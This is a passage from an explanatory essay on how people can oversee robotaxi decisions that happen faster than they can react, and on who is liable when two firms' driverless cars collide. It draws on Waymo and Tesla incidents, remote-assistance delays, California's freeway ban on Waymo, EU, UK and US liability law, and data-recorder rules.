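The shared rule would then itself be a common cause of failure, and it would be harder to repair than one firm's software. Waymo installed its school-bus update in 12 days, while aviation took most of a decade to correct the reversal logic in TCAS after the near collision over Japan in 2001. This is a reason to keep the shared part small, since engineers can test a rule that compares two numbers far more thoroughly than a complete driving system.

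## What people can still supervise

Engineers can test a shared priority rule thoroughly before any car uses it, but nobody can check each use of it on the road. In the negotiation example, the Waymo car and the Tesla each had about 1.8 seconds in which it could still decide to stop. People can supervise such decisions in three ways:

1. They can approve each decision. The machine proposes an action and waits until a person agrees, as when a satellite operator's staff must sign off an avoidance manoeuvre.
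2. They can watch with the power to intervene. The machine acts alone unless a person stops or corrects it, which was the arrangement in NASA's Starling tests.
3. They can set limits beforehand. They decide where the machine may operate and what it may do there, and the machine acts alone within those limits. A maximum speed is an example.

Engineers often call approval "human in the loop" and watching "human on the loop". Approval cannot work at the junction, because the car would have to keep moving while it waited for an answer. Watching hardly works either. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median delay of 150 ms each way between its cars and its US assistance centres. If a remote supervisor took 1.5 seconds to react, the total would be 1.8 seconds, which would use up all the available time before the brakes began to act. In February 2026 Waymo also had only about 70 assistants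 on duty for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and it says they do not monitor cars continuously.

### Does speed rule out oversight?

These numbers suggest a simple argument:

1. Machines make some decisions faster than a person can respond.
2. Overseeing a decision requires being able to intervene in it.
3. Therefore nobody oversees those decisions.

The claim about speed is true of moving cars, but not of cars that have already stopped or of satellites, whose operators often have days to decide. The claim about intervention is easier to doubt. A bank manager who limits a cash machine to $500 per withdrawal never sees the individual withdrawals and cannot stop one, but still controls how much the machine can pay out each time.

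In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person can control an outcome without being close to it in space or time. Being present is not enough either, since someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which some critics hold that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead propose two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

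Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that matter to them, so it would act differently if those facts changed in a way that mattered. One of their examples is a program that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background of the wolf photographs. A car's planner could have a similar fault. It might give way correctly in every test because the other car always arrived first, then fail when two cars arrived together.

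Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but is still responsible for the crash because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, an engineer can be responsible for a decision that a car makes months after they worked on it.

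Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to collision avoidance in aircraft. Pilots normally defer to the computer in a split-second emergency, though this rule was still unsettled at the time of the Überlingen collision. Pilots therefore have a duty to check beforehand that the system will let them do what they ought to do. They also rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, so responsibility for a failure may lie with one of them.

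On this account, people can oversee a decision without being able to intervene in it, so the argument fails. But the conditions are demanding, and nothing guarantees that anyone meets them at the Austin junction. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how control can disappear without anyone intending it. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders overestimate the weapon. Two robotaxi firms could leave a similar gap if the engineers at each firm expected the other firm's car to brake in a close case. Each firm might understand its own car well without knowing what the two cars would do together.

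### Encounters that nobody foresaw

A defender of the argument can reply that limits set beforehand cover only encounters that someone foresaw. As far as is known, nobody has written a rule for a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab meeting in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. If the rules do not fit and no person can respond in time, nobody oversees what happens next.

A rule written for a particular situation, such as which car goes first at a crossroads, doesn't help in a situation nobody foresaw, but a more general rule can. A rule that a car must always be able to stop within half the distance it can see applies equally to a Tesla, a fallen tree or something the car's designers never imagined. However, general rules mostly require a car to slow down or stop, and stopping can create a new danger, as it did with the stranded robotaxis in Wuhan. General rules can therefore reduce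 the harm from an unforeseen encounter, but they don't resolve it.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that a weapon that started attacks by itself in an unstructured environment, without human supervision, would not be under meaningful human control. A city street is more structured than a battlefield, but still hard to predict. They also suggest changing the environment so that hard cases come up less often, for example by giving automated cars their own lanes. Giving each firm its own pick-up area at an airport would similarly reduce encounters between different firms' cars.

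How well people control fast decisions depends on how quickly they notice situations the rules do not cover. They can learn of these when a car sends a request for help, or later from tests, reports and investigations.

### Advice from a distance

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven US firms how they use remote assistance, in which a person far away advises the car. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, delays in this assistance varied widely. A dash in the table means the report gives no figure.

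| Firm | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo | 150 ms (US staff), 250 ms (staff abroad) | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. No research or federal standard has established how much delay is dangerous for remote advice, so each firm decides for itself.

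When a person remotely advises a driverless vehicle, the time they take to look and think matters more than the network delay. Markey published the firms' replies in one file, which begins with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. Waymo wrote that the average time between a request and the answer is "a matter of seconds". A car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres in three seconds. Waymo added that the requests are not meant to help avoid collisions, which the on-board system does alone. Aurora, which makes driverless trucks, wrote that a missing answer should not affect safety, because the truck would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

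Waymo says that people advise its cars but do not control them. The car's software sends a question, such as whether a path around an obstacle is acceptable, and keeps driving while it waits. It resolves most of its questions before a person replies, and it can reject the advice. In one example from the letter, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

When software refers some of its decisions to a person, that person's role is closer to approving decisions than to watching them, but the software determines which ones the person sees. It may never refer a wrong decision if its confidence in that decision is high. Two Waymo cars collided at Phoenix airport after one set off while the other was already reversing, so a person would probably not have seen the decisions that led to the collision in time to change them.

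None of the seven firms disclosed how often people remotely help its cars. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said the raw number is a poor measure of how well its system drives. May Mobility wrote that firms measure it differently, so comparisons could be misleading. Motional disclosed only a breakdown by type, in which unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026.

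Waymo's staffing figures limit how many requests its assistants could answer. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 assistants working without a break could answer 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, so that would be about one request every 3 miles. The actual number of requests could be far lower. Markey's office argues that without that number, neither lawmakers nor the public can judge how independent these cars are.

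### A wrong answer about a school bus

A car can also send the right query and receive the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

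The car's software then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five passenger vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the assistant replied. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The assistant may have misjudged the images, perhaps because other vehicles were driving past the bus. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence might explain the mistake, but neither seems likely. The car was stationary, so a delay of a fraction of a second made little difference. The assistant was in Michigan, and the staff without US licences whom Markey criticised work in the Philippines.

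The case also weakens the firms' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. That safeguard works when the car's own sensors clearly contradict the advice, as with the cyclist. The Waymo software needed confirmation about the bus, so it had little basis for rejecting the answer. Cars are therefore least able to check advice when they most need it. A limit set beforehand could have required the car to stay stopped until the bus moved on, which would have been safe.

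### Too many questions at once

During the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, nearly a third of the city lost electricity and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

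A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 assistants each answer a request in 30 seconds, so they handle 140 a minute. If 200 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes more than four minutes to reach a person. The waiting cars also block junctions, which may lead other cars to send requests.

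Waymo concluded that it had asked for too much human confirmation. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* reports that Waymo lawyer Allison Drutchas later said the company needed to identify times and places in which a car should proceed even without an answer from a person. The car would still yield to other traffic as at a four-way stop. Waymo replaced some approvals with a limit set beforehand because people could not keep up when requests peaked.

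Outside experts blamed Waymo's planning more than its cars. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said it showed a need to regulate how firms use remote assistance (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

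Bryant Walker Smith noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Remote assistants may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the firm's system treats every car as independent. It would be harder still with two firms. If a Waymo car and a Zoox car blocked each other, each firm's assistant would receive a request about only one of them, and both might advise reversing or both might advise waiting. A shared telephone line between the assistance centres would be a cheap remedy, since stopped cars can wait a minute.

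### Driving from a distance

Tesla also allows its remote staff to drive its cars. In its letter to Markey, the company called this a last resort for moving a stuck car. An operator can take over only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and can drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo wrote that it has never used remote driving. It has a tool that lets trained staff prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

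Two crashes in Austin show that a human at the controls is not automatically safer. In July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi would not move forward, and its onboard safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 a monitor asked for help with navigation, and another remote operator took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

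Delay may have contributed, since a car at 8 mph travels about a metre in 300 ms. But the crash reports do not establish the cause, and the operators' limited view is an equally plausible explanation. By October there had been five crashes under remote driving, the latest two at about 1 mph or less (UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*).

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) observed that every remote intervention in a crash report had ended in a collision. This is almost inevitable, because firms file these reports only after crashes. Tesla does not disclose how often its operators drive without incident, so nobody outside the company can calculate the risk.

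### Slower forms of oversight

Regulators take days or months to act, so they oversee how a firm's cars drive in general, not single decisions. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes the rules California adopted on 28 April 2026 as the most comprehensive in the US. They do not apply at the Austin junction, but they show how far a regulator has gone. Robotaxi firms in California must also meet requirements from the state's utilities commission (Covington, *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026).

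Before a firm can offer rides in ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles, software and operations are safe. This testing provides little evidence about how safely its cars interact with other firms' cars. If a test car had one real encounter with another firm's driverless car every 1,000 miles, it would have 50 in 50,000 miles. Even if none ended in a collision, the firm could conclude only that the risk per encounter was probably below 6%. A firm could also drive all its test miles in a district where no competitor operates.

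Under the rules, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can also limit a firm's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. Local emergency officials can declare a zone off limits, and firms must then order their cars out within two minutes. This is the regulators' fastest tool, and an official could send the same order to every firm, so it is closer to a trading halt than a ban on one firm is. But its purpose is to clear the way for emergency crews, and an official could use it to break up a jam between two firms' cars only after noticing the jam.

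Crash reports come after the event. In 2026, up to 19 November, firms reported 572 crashes involving automated vehicles in California, and Waymo's cars were in 536 of them (Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026)). Waymo had by far the largest fleet, so the count does not show that its cars are more dangerous. The new rules add data on miles driven, sudden hard braking and immobilised vehicles. Hard-braking reports could reveal near misses between two firms' cars, but only if they included exact times and places and the regulator looked for matches.

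Publication can also be slow. Until May 2026, Tesla had all its crash narratives in the federal data blacked out as confidential, so outsiders could not learn that a remote operator had been driving in the Austin crash of July 2025.

### The freeway ban

California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving shows that action against a permit is powerful but slow. The dates come from Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026), and the federal recall reports.

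| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 May | Waymo cars drive into closed freeway lanes, and the company soon pauses its freeway rides |
| June | Waymo recalls the cars and updates their software |
| July | Freeway rides resume |
| 5 November | Three Waymo cars enter a construction zone on US 101 |
| 6 November | A Waymo car tries to pass police vehicles that are holding back traffic in San Francisco |
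| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, and Waymo stops freeway rides in its other markets too |

The California DMV called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It said the latest incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The freeway ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrections work, but Waymo can still carry passengers on ordinary streets.

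The ban partly answers the argument about speed, because it removed a whole class of fast decisions without anyone having to review one in real time. It also did not depend on a collision, and crash rates alone would have given the regulator little reason to act. Waymo said that the construction-zone incidents had caused no crashes or injuries, and the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling.

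But the DMV acted six days after the first November incident and almost six months after the one in May, and Waymo's cars kept making decisions on freeways for much of that time. The ban also dealt with one firm's repeated fault, which investigators could describe without studying any other firm's software. A stand-off between a Waymo car and a Zoox would be harder to handle with a ban, because each car might have followed its own firm's rules. The DMV could restrict both firms, but would first need to find out what had gone wrong between their cars.

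### Testing two firms' cars together

The California DMV's summary of its rules lists no test of how one firm's cars interact with another's, and no road regulator is publicly known to require one. Apart from orders to clear an emergency zone, existing oversight covers one firm at a time. Encounters between different firms' cars become known only by chance, through a crash narrative or a passer-by's video.

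Firms could test their cars together on a closed track without revealing their software. A regulator would send the cars towards each other at junctions, in narrow streets and round parked lorries. If two firms' cars completed 300 runs without a collision, the risk of a collision on each run would probably be below 1% in situations like those tested. Testing all ten pairs of firms in Texas's first counts would take 3,000 runs, or 250 hours of track time at five minutes a run. Such a test would also allow somebody to understand how the two firms' cars behave together, which the tracing condition requires.

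A track test would cover only the situations its designers thought of, so the regulator would have to add new ones as reports came in. A software release that changes how a firm's cars predict other vehicles could also make earlier results out of date. Repeating every run after every release would be impractical, but a regulator could ask for a short set of repeat runs when a release changes prediction or planning, and run the full programme once a year.

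## Who answers for a collision between two firms' systems

Even if regulators tested every firm's cars against every other's, some would still collide, and the people hurt would want to know who answers for it. That question combines who caused the collision, who was at fault, who has to pay, and who can explain what happened, and all four answers can be different. Suppose a garage fits a van's brakes badly and the van runs into a parked car. The driver caused the damage, the garage was at fault, the garage's insurer pays, and an engineer who examines the brakes can explain the accident.

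Responsibility is harder to settle when two driverless cars collide. The movements of both cars usually contribute to the collision. Software can't be careless, so fault depends on what people at each firm did months earlier. The law may make a firm pay even if nobody there did anything wrong. Explaining the collision may require records from both firms, and outsiders rarely get either firm's. For example, after a Waymo car hit a Serve delivery robot in West Hollywood, Waymo's account was the only evidence that the robot had crossed against the signal.

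### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. The argument has five steps:

1. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what the machine does.
2. This is fair only if the maker or operator can predict how the machine will behave.
3. If a machine learns its behaviour, its maker and operator cannot predict it, even in principle.
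4. It is therefore unfair to hold them responsible for what it does.
5. Society will not give up such machines, so some harm will have nobody to answer for it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can control a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it.

Step 3 is doubtful for robotaxis, because firms such as Waymo train and test each version before releasing it. Suppose simulation shows a car braking hard for no reason about once in 50,000 miles (an invented rate). A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would brake this way about 80 times a week. The firm can't predict where each incident will happen, but it knew to expect them when it released the software.

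Step 2 is too strict, because people also answer for risks they knowingly create. The owner of a dangerous dog answers for its bites without knowing in advance whom it will bite. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition likewise requires that someone understood what the system could do, not that they foresaw each act.

Matthias applied the conclusion to legal liability as well as moral responsibility, but it is weakest for legal liability. The law can make a firm pay damages without finding anyone at fault, as EU product liability law has done since 1985.

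The argument still partly holds for blame. If a carefully tested car kills someone in a way its engineers could not have foreseen, paying compensation does not identify anyone who did wrong. But the same is true when a sound tyre bursts without warning, so learning machines may make such cases more common without creating a new kind.

### Two cars that both work as designed

Two firms' cars could collide even if neither car had any learned behaviour and each firm could predict its own car exactly. For example, if the firms' private priority rules conflict, both cars may enter a junction at once. Each car would be following its specification, and the danger would come from combining two sets of rules that nobody designed to work together.

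This can happen because a specification usually guarantees safety only if others behave in certain ways. If the Tesla brakes harder than the Waymo car's following distance allows for, it violates the Waymo car's assumption while following all its own rules. Matthias's gap arises because nobody can predict what one machine will do. Here, the two firms' engineers could predict the collision by combining what they know, but neither firm knows enough to predict it alone.

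General safety rules do not settle who is responsible when two firms' systems collide. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft required that a system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision" but set no numerical performance limits (Sidley, *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). That requirement is easy to apply when a car drives into a wall, but when two cars collide at a junction, each firm can argue that the other's car caused the collision.

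Neither firm could easily claim to be surprised, though. Texas publishes how many driverless cars each firm has registered, so a firm that never tested its cars with its competitors' has arguably been careless, even if its own car met every requirement. A firm that asked for joint tests and was refused would have a much better defence than one that never asked.

### One collision, three legal tests

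Suppose car B is following car A, which belongs to a different firm, at 50 km/h and a legal distance of 12 metres. A's software wrongly detects a pedestrian, and A brakes at 9 m/s². B swerves out of the lane and hits a cyclist, whose medical costs and lost wages come to $300,000.

A stopped in 10.7 metres. If B had stayed in its lane and started braking at 7 m/s² half a second after A, it would have stopped 2 metres behind A. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, it would have hit A at about 12 km/h. The swerve was therefore either unnecessary or worse than the collision it avoided, but B's software may have predicted a harder impact.

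A negligence claim concerns people's conduct, so the cyclist would have to show that a firm failed to take reasonable care and that this led to the injury. In A's case, the evidence would be what the firm knew about false alarms and the drawbacks of reducing them. Suppose a sensitive setting causes 80 false stops a week and misses one real pedestrian a year, while a less sensitive one causes 20 false stops a week and misses ten pedestrians a year. Choosing the sensitive setting may have been reasonable. In B's case, the cyclist would need records showing whether the firm had tested how the car responds to sudden stops ahead, and whether the software checked the next lane before it swerved. A's firm would argue that B could have stopped. B's firm would reply that anyone who brakes hard for no reason should expect the car behind to react.

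A product defect claim is about the car, so the care its engineers took matters much less. A's defect would be fairly easy to prove if its recordings showed an empty road. B's would be harder to prove, because the cyclist would need an expert to replay the same seconds in simulation and show that a safer car would have stayed in lane. In many US states the claimant must also show that a safer design was feasible.

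If both firms are liable, a court can divide the fault between them, for example 40% to A's firm and 60% to B's. The amount the cyclist receives then depends on whether each firm owes only its own share or the cyclist can demand the whole sum from either firm, a rule called joint and several liability.

| Rule | Most that A's firm owes | Most that B's firm owes | What the cyclist gets if B's firm is bankrupt |
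|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm owes its own share | $120,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |

Under joint and several liability, the cyclist still receives only $300,000, and the firm that paid can try to recover part of it from the other. To set the percentages, the court needs both cars' records on one timeline, because a difference of 0.2 seconds changes what B could have done.

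### The European Union

EU member states must apply *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) to products first placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The directive counts software as a product. It also treats a firm that builds robotaxis for its own use as a manufacturer, so the firm can be liable even if it never sells a car.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so meeting the firm's own specification is not a defence. The table applies the main rules to the cyclist's claim.

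| Rule | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | If both cars are defective, the cyclist can claim the full amount from either firm |
| Acts of third parties | If only A is defective, its firm cannot reduce its bill because B's swerve also contributed |
| Disclosure of evidence | Once the cyclist has made a plausible case, the court can order each defendant to hand over relevant evidence |
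| Presumption of defect | The court presumes a defect if a firm withholds that evidence, if its car broke a safety rule meant to prevent this harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage |
| Technical difficulty | If proof is excessively difficult, the cyclist need show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely |

The firms can rebut these presumptions. A's firm might show, for example, that a reflection had caused false readings in every available sensor. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that can be expected to be used with the car. It is unclear whether this includes a competitor's car on the same street, since the wording fits connected devices better than unrelated cars in traffic.

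One defence, which resembles Matthias's argument, lets a firm escape liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. According to the directive's recitals (Council of the EU, 2024), the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the firm knew. A firm might argue that it had no access to a competitor's secret software, but this would be hard to defend if a track test could have revealed the conflict between the two systems.

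A more basic limit is that the directive applies only if at least one car is defective. Otherwise the cyclist has to rely on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in late 2025, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

The new rules will also take effect at different times across the EU, because a directive applies between private parties only through national laws. By June 2026 only Hungary had adopted its law, and ten other states had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. The drafts include the German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December (Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)). Cars already in service generally stay under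 the 1985 rules, so both sets of rules will apply for years.

### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, if an insured automated vehicle wholly or partly causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, and the argument about fault can wait until later. This rule comes from the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, although people often attribute it to the newer Act of 2024. The victim does not have to prove carelessness or a defect, but their own carelessness could reduce the payment. The legal scholar Goudkamp calls the Act by far the most significant development in UK law on civil liability for automated vehicles.

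The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the car's maker. This works well if the other vehicle had a human driver who was at fault. The outcome is less clear when two automated cars each caused part of the accident. Both insurers would be liable to the cyclist, and the Act has no formula for dividing the sum between them. It rules out an ordinary contribution claim and makes the other liable party owe "the same liability" to the insurer that paid. Read literally, this could let whichever insurer pays first pass on the whole bill.

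UK product liability law dates from 1987. The Law Commission's *Product liability* provisionally proposes treating software and AI systems as products and presuming a defect where evidence is exceptionally hard to obtain. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to make recommendations late that year.

### The United States and the Benavides verdict

In the US, liability for crashes falls mostly under state law, and states differ on how much each defendant owes. In Texas, a defendant generally owes the whole sum only if its share of the responsibility is above 50%. B's firm, at 60%, could therefore owe the cyclist all $300,000, while A's firm would owe at most $120,000. Florida normally limits each defendant to its own share. California makes defendants jointly liable for measurable losses such as medical bills, but not for pain and suffering.

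A Florida case shows how a jury can divide fault between a person and a machine's maker. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent to look for a phone he had dropped and went through an intersection at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking. The Florida trial was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

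In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette Law School (2025). According to Fortune (2025), McGee had already settled with the victims, and Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million. Tesla owed $242.57 million. Of this, $42.57 million was its 33% share of the compensation, which implies total compensation of about $129 million. The other $200 million was punitive damages, meant to punish Tesla and deter others, which the jury awarded against Tesla alone. The division of fault therefore determined less than a fifth of what Tesla owed.

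The verdict still stands, but Tesla has appealed. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn it, finding that the evidence more than supported it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation (快科技, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). If the limit were based only on Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argued that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability gives firms a reason to make safer products. In November Tesla again urged the court to vacate the verdict, blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, *Tesla Asks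 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The case is only a partial guide to a collision between two driverless cars. Autopilot required a driver to supervise it, and McGee admitted that he was wrong to let his phone distract him. Cars A and B have no drivers who could admit fault, so a jury would depend on the cars' records and each firm's interpretation of them.

### What recorders store

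The new UN rules require a data recorder for automated driving. The UK government's consultation paper *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* describes the draft requirements. The recorder keeps a short entry with the time and place of routine events, for example when the system starts or stops, and of the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre. Around a safety-critical event such as a collision, it also keeps sensor data, the car's movements, and the acceleration, braking and steering that the system requested. In March 2026 a UN working group agreed to make camera images compulsory from 7 seconds before the event to 7 seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

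These rules might not preserve the most important evidence in the example. Car A braked when nothing was in its way, but it was not in a collision itself. Its recorder would log an emergency manoeuvre but might not keep the sensor data that would show an empty road. In March, the working group was still discussing how to treat near misses.

Evidence can also be lost before anyone asks for it, because the draft UN guidelines set no period for keeping the records. The UK government is considering 39 months, which covers the three years a victim has to sue and three months to retrieve the data. Suppliers have resisted broad requirements, and CLEPA's *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) warns that keeping non-essential data would raise storage costs and complicate vehicles. That is a fair objection to storing whole journeys, but a weaker one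 to saving a few extra seconds after each emergency stop. Such requirements would not apply to a robotaxi in Austin without US national or state rules.

### Why two logs may disagree

The two cars' clocks may differ. Suppose A's log shows that A braked at 14:03:07.2, and B's log shows that B reacted at 14:03:07.7. The delay appears to be 0.5 seconds, short enough for B to have stopped safely. But if B's clock was 0.2 seconds slow, the true delay was 0.7 seconds. If the cars had touched, both logs would show the jolt, and an investigator could use it to align them. Otherwise, the investigator might look for A's brake lights in B's camera images, but at ten images a second, that gives the time only to within about a tenth of a second. Stamping every measurement with satellite time would remove most of the problem.

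The logs may also record objects differently. A's log might list a "pedestrian" where B's lists nothing. The missing entry does not prove that the road was empty, because A was blocking B's view. The firms may use different categories, so a plastic bag might be "debris" in one log and "unknown object" in the other. The UN working group approved common definitions for detected objects in February 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026).

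Intent is the hardest thing to compare. A's log might record a plan to stop while B's records a forecast that A would keep going. Both entries can be accurate, since B's records only what B expected A to do. The UK paper lists the system's own intended actions among the data to store, but not its forecasts of other vehicles. B's forecast would help explain the swerve, so investigators would probably need the fuller records that firms keep for their own development. Even these may show only which path a learned planner preferred, not why.

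### Who may see both logs

Access depends on who is asking and where the collision happened.

| Who asks | How they can get both logs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The cyclist, in the EU | A court orders each defendant to disclose evidence | The cyclist must sue both firms and first make a plausible case |
| The cyclist, in the US | Both sides exchange evidence before trial | The cyclist has to file a lawsuit, and the court may keep the evidence confidential |
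| An insurer, in Great Britain | By agreement with the firms | The government is still considering a duty to share data |
| An official inspector, in Great Britain | The inspector can demand information from anyone | Passing it on without authority is a crime |

Firms worry that a competitor could learn trade secrets from their logs. EU courts can order measures to keep such evidence confidential. A neutral expert could also examine both logs and publish only the relevant findings, such as how long B took to respond. Firms would have to document their log formats so that the expert could interpret them. The UN group planned to submit guidance in July on access to recorder data, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

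### Strict liability, a fund or an investigator

Under strict operator liability, a firm pays for harm that its car helps to cause, even if the car was not defective and nobody was careless. Germany already makes a vehicle's keeper pay for most injuries on this basis, and the British insurer rule comes close. If two firms' cars collide, the law could divide the cost equally unless one firm proves that the other should pay more, which would give each firm a reason to keep good records.

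Strict liability would also encourage firms to coordinate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that collisions between two firms' cars cost $1 million a year, and a common priority rule would prevent 90% of them for $200,000 a year per firm. The rule would cut each firm's annual costs from $500,000 to $250,000, including its share of the remaining collisions. But the incentive is too weak if one firm has to pay for the whole fix. A firm that could prevent the same collisions alone for $600,000 a year would not do it, because it would save only $450,000 of its own collision costs, although the two firms together would save $900,000.

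A shared fund would compensate victims from a levy on every driverless mile, without anyone having to prove which car was responsible. The European Union's directive lets member states use such schemes, preferably without public money, when no firm is liable or the liable firm is insolvent. In Britain the Motor Insurers' Bureau already compensates victims of uninsured drivers. But a fund that was the main source of compensation would weaken the incentive to drive safely. If two firms each drove 50 million miles and one caused 90% of $5 million in injuries, a flat levy of 5 cents a mile would charge each of them $2.5 million. Basing the levy on each firm's record would be fairer, but someone would again have to work out who caused each collision. A fund is therefore better suited to the cases that insurers and courts leave uncovered.

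Independent investigation on the aviation model can establish what happened in a collision, but it does not compensate anyone. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) provides for inspectors who determine the cause of an incident but not blame or liability. They can demand data from any person, enter premises with a warrant and work with air, sea and rail investigators. Obstructing them can lead to two years in prison. The inspectors could put both firms' logs on one timeline without either firm having to sue the other.

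The inspectors could not examine every crash involving a large robotaxi fleet. But investigators could for now examine every collision between automated machines from two firms, because only one has been documented.

Investigators may learn more about an accident if courts cannot use what firms tell them, but the cyclist might need that information to win a claim. The British Act leaves the use of inspectors' reports in court to later regulations. US law keeps the NTSB's findings on probable cause out of damages suits. The conflict is much smaller if an insurer has to pay the cyclist first, because the cyclist then does not need the report. This is a good reason to combine independent investigation with strict operator liability or the British insurance rule.

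British inspectors can also investigate incidents that could have caused damage but did not. If an authorised driverless car in Britain swerved to avoid another firm's car, as the Tesla did in Austin in February 2026, the inspectors could demand both cars' logs even if nobody was hurt.
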